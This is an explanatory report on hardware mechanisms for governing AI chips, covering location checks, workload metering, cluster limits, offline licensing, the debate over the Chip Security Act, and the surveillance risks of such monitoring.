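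Hardware fuzzing feeds a design many automatically generated inputs and checks whether it violates set rules. It can find faults that nobody thought to look for, but finding none does not prove that none exist. For example, if a Trojan activates only on receiving one particular 64-bit number, a fuzzer that tried a billion different numbers a second would need about 290 years on average to find that number.

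*SymbFuzz* (2025), by Basu and four colleagues, guides fuzzing with symbolic execution, which treats inputs as unknowns and calculates which values would lead to a chosen part of the design. In principle, it could find the Trojan's trigger without trying every number, if the design is simple enough to analyse and the Trojan's effect violates the rules. But symbolic execution works on a description of the design, so it cannot find a Trojan that the factory added later.

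## What could be deployed soon and what still needs research

O'Gara and colleagues favour methods that would also work on existing chips, because major changes to a chip's design could take several years to reach production, and manufacturers are meanwhile producing more and more chips without any governance mechanism. Some of these methods may need only new firmware or drivers. O'Gara and colleagues list open research questions for all four mechanisms, but they do not rank the mechanisms, rate their feasibility or say when any of them could be ready. The last column of this table is therefore an interpretation of their text.

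| Mechanism | What exists | What is missing | Main way round it | Likely readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Signed replies, timed by servers | A key the owner cannot copy | Put the key in a device elsewhere | Near-term for owners who cooperate |
| Workload reports | Performance counters, TEEs | Secure meters, reliable totals for whole clusters | Leave out chips or split the work | Near-term for rough reports, open for trustworthy ones |
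| Cluster limits | Encryption on some links | Links between chips whose keys a regulator controls | Train over slow links | Open |
| Offline licensing | Secure boot, paid feature licences | A meter and throttle that resist the owner | Disable either one | Open |

### Location checks

Location verification appears closest to use, because a chip that can already sign messages may need no new circuits to answer a timed challenge. Suppose a server in Singapore receives a correctly signed reply after 10 milliseconds. The signal had to travel both ways in that time, so the greatest possible distance to the chip is:

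- at the speed of light in fibre: 200 km per millisecond × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km
- at the speed of light in a vacuum: 300 km per millisecond × 10 / 2 = 1,500 km

The larger figure is safer because radio and satellite signals travel faster than signals in fibre. Even with that figure, the reply would rule out a data centre in mainland China or on the southern Chinese island of Hainan, which is about 2,000 km from Singapore. The same reply to a server in Hanoi would not rule out China, because Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border.

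All of this assumes that nobody has copied the chip's key. A smuggler could not pass the test by forwarding the challenge from Singapore to a chip in China, because the extra distance would delay the reply. But a device in Singapore with a copy of that chip's key could answer on time. TEE.fail extracted keys of this kind from server processors, though not from an Nvidia AI chip.

O'Gara and colleagues also ask how accurate the method would be near countries under export controls, whether it could handle millions of chips, and how often it would wrongly flag an honest owner. Some developers keep data centres off the internet for security, and chips there could not answer an online challenge. Attackers might also flood the servers with traffic or tamper with their clocks. Using many servers would help, and one protocol they cite still works when a certain share of servers is compromised. Satellite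 signals that are harder to forge than GPS might improve accuracy near borders, but owners would probably have to install antennas.

### Workload reports

Nvidia's H100 already has suitable performance counters, according to Ansari, so a cooperative developer could report its activity now. A regulator who doubted the developer would need secure meters and some assurance that the report covered every chip.

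Measuring a whole training run is difficult even if every chip reports accurately. A developer could split a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally among three cloud companies. Each company would see 4 × 10^25 operations, less than half the reporting threshold in the revoked US order. Each share would still exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25, but none of the companies would know the size of the whole run.

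Checking the training data is also difficult because developers often split a model across many chips, and only some of those chips handle the raw data. The rest work on intermediate results, so a TEE on one of them might never receive the data it was supposed to check. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want research on how TEEs across a cluster could produce a joint report.

### Cluster limits and decentralised training

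The H100 has dedicated circuits for encrypting traffic between the AI chip and the server's main processor. O'Gara and colleagues note that confidential computing across several chips would probably require similar circuits on NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection between chips. Demand from customers who want to protect their models from theft might therefore give manufacturers a commercial reason to add these circuits, which are part of what a cluster limit needs. Without them, chips could occasionally challenge one another to prove their identity, but this would be less secure.

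It is also unclear which component should enforce the limit. Nvidia's management software can show an operator how a whole cluster is connected, but an owner might be able to tamper with it cheaply, and many data centres use equipment from several suppliers. Individual devices are easier to secure but have less information about the cluster. A network switch, for example, receives information only about the devices directly connected to it.

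If the fast links were blocked, an owner could send data through the servers' main processors. That would slow training, and designers could add further delay to discourage this workaround. Decentralised training is a more serious challenge, because groups of chips that combine their results only occasionally need fast links much less.

As a hypothetical example, a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A link of 100 gigabits per second carries 12.5 gigabytes per second, so it would need 16 seconds to send one full update. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the groups exchange updates after every step, they spend more time communicating than computing. Exchanging updates every 500 steps instead adds 16 seconds to 5,000 seconds of computation, or about 0.3%.

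A regulator could respond by lowering the limit, but it would have to fall to about 0.3 gigabits per second just to double the training time. At that speed, an honest operator would need more than 80 minutes to copy the model out of its pod. These figures assume that a model trained with so few exchanges learns as well as one trained in the usual way, which researchers on decentralised training are trying to achieve. If they succeed, a regulator may have to count clusters as well as chips, possibly in several countries.

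### Licences

Secure boot and Intel's paid feature licences, sold as Intel On Demand, show that the cryptography for offline licensing is fairly mature. Petrie's safeguards against forged and shared licences are simple, but the one against reuse needs care. O'Gara and colleagues word the rule so that the chip rejects any licence number lower than the last one it used. An owner could still reuse the latest licence, so the chip should reject an equal number too. It must also store the last number while the power is off, or old licences would become valid again.

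None of these safeguards matters if the owner can stop the meter or bypass the throttle. O'Gara and colleagues say researchers still need to learn how people could bypass throttles on current chips. Intel's product does not show that throttles on AI chips would resist tampering, because a customer who bypassed it would gain a few processor features rather than an unlicensed AI cluster.

Shorter licences would stop a stolen chip sooner, but they would have to be issued more often. An operator with 100,000 chips in constant use would need about 5.2 million licences a year if each lasted a week, and 1.2 million if each lasted a month. With weekly licences, a week-long failure at the licensing office could also stop every honest customer's chips. O'Gara and colleagues leave open who should issue licences, and suggest designs that would let several governments issue them jointly.

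### Ansari's ratings

Ansari does give ratings, on a four-point scale:

- **Currently deployable:** a working prototype or production system exists.
- **Near-term:** the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research.
- **Requires R&D:** it is technically plausible, but there is no working prototype.
- **Speculative:** it is an idea with no clear way to build it.

The ratings come from published work, not from new tests, and where sources disagreed Ansari took the more cautious view.

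Ansari rates workload classification as deployable now where the cloud company cooperates. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power use, network traffic and memory activity. Nobody has systematically tested them against developers who disguise their work, so Ansari rates a version that could withstand such evasion as near-term. That rating may be optimistic, since developers can keep changing how they disguise their work.

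Even without evasion, 95% accuracy could produce many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 computing jobs were AI training, and the classifier were wrong 5% of the time for both kinds of job, it would correctly flag 95 training jobs but also flag 495 others, so only about one flag in six would be right. A regulator could use the classifier to decide which jobs to examine, but could not treat a flag as proof that a developer had broken a rule.

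On-chip metering gets the lower rating of "requires R&D". Ansari also places enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms, which suggests a similar view of licences and cluster caps. The 2024 CNAS report, which Ansari cites, estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms fully, and another four years to get them into wide enough use. If the companies started at the end of 2026, wide use would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that chipmaking may be spread across more companies by then, which would make common rules harder to impose.

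Ansari sees value in adapting existing chip features, as do O'Gara and colleagues. Existing counters are the cheapest and quickest basis for a meter, but Ansari considers them the easiest for a dishonest owner to cheat. Ansari would use them for domestic regulation of cooperative companies, and would use enclosed guarantee processors where governments need more assurance.

### Industry objections and the Chip Security Act

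In the United States, the argument over feasibility has centred on the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 to detect the smuggling of exported AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could do what the bill required.

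Neither statement is strong evidence, because the association's members have a commercial interest in avoiding new requirements and Foster has an interest in presenting his bill as practical. Foster says Nvidia put nothing in writing. The company did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his story.

Nvidia's own product, Fleet Intelligence, is better evidence. Introduced in 2025, it lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. It uses server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and that the company would require non-US "neoclouds", which rent out AI chips, to use it for US government audits. Bloomberg's reporters saw the policy as a shift from Nvidia's earlier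 opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026).

Fleet Intelligence is strong evidence that location reporting is feasible for willing customers, but not that the reports would withstand tampering by a dishonest owner. Nvidia has confirmed that the software can indicate which country a chip is in, but would not tell Reuters whether it could prevent smuggling. A smuggler would have no reason to install it. It could still help catch a registered customer who resells chips, because if a company bought 10,000 and only 9,000 reported, inspectors would know to investigate that company. Current coverage is also small compared with the more than 100,000 chips that O'Gara and colleagues estimate a frontier developer typically trains on.

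The government could comply with the proposed Chip Security Act without requiring timed location checks or new hardware. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require some security mechanism on exported chips, using "techniques that are feasible and appropriate". The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic inspections would count. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners could move chips before an inspection and wants inspectors to arrive at random or at very short notice.

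The bill was still pending on 3 December 2026, one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers were considering adding to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. That day Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for adding a group of chip measures, which probably includes the Chip Security Act, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate. Such licensing would depend on much less mature technology than location checks do.

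Also on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. According to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), lawmakers also worry that Chinese companies could use restricted chips remotely. Location checks would not detect this, because a chip that a data centre in Malaysia rents to a Chinese company is still in Malaysia. Cloud companies would have to check who their customers are, a measure Ansari rates as near-term.

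### Surveillance and backdoors

Some objections would remain even if every mechanism worked. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, with a built-in backdoor that let government agencies access people's voice messages after showing they had the authority. Critics objected to the threat to privacy and to technical weaknesses that could have led to leaks, and the chip never came into wide use. O'Gara and colleagues treat it as a warning that people may reject AI chip monitoring for similar reasons.

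The Clipper chip gave access to what people said, so it resembles a monitor that could read an AI chip's memory far more than it resembles a signed count of clock cycles. Leaks could also do harm beyond the company whose secrets got out. O'Gara and colleagues fear that developers might copy a rival's breakthrough, or rush their own work because they expect their secrets to leak.

Their first safeguard is to monitor only the large systems that pose the greatest risk, leaving out gaming chips and most other hardware. They want chips to share only specified measurements, with the owner's knowledge and consent. They also want legal limits on what officials may see and do, protection for whistleblowers, and a review at least once a year.

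Other safeguards would be technical, and two of them are also part of the flexHEG design. Requiring several countries to approve any change to the monitoring rules would stop a single government from expanding the surveillance, but it would probably delay urgent security fixes. Publishing the mechanism's design would let owners look for hidden functions, but it might help attackers or reveal trade secrets.

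A chip could also enforce agreed rules itself and report nothing. That would protect privacy better than regular reports but give more power to whoever controlled the rules or issued the licences. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that a body with that power would attract attackers even if it never abused its position. An intruder might use its reporting system to steal secrets or its enforcement system to disrupt lawful work.
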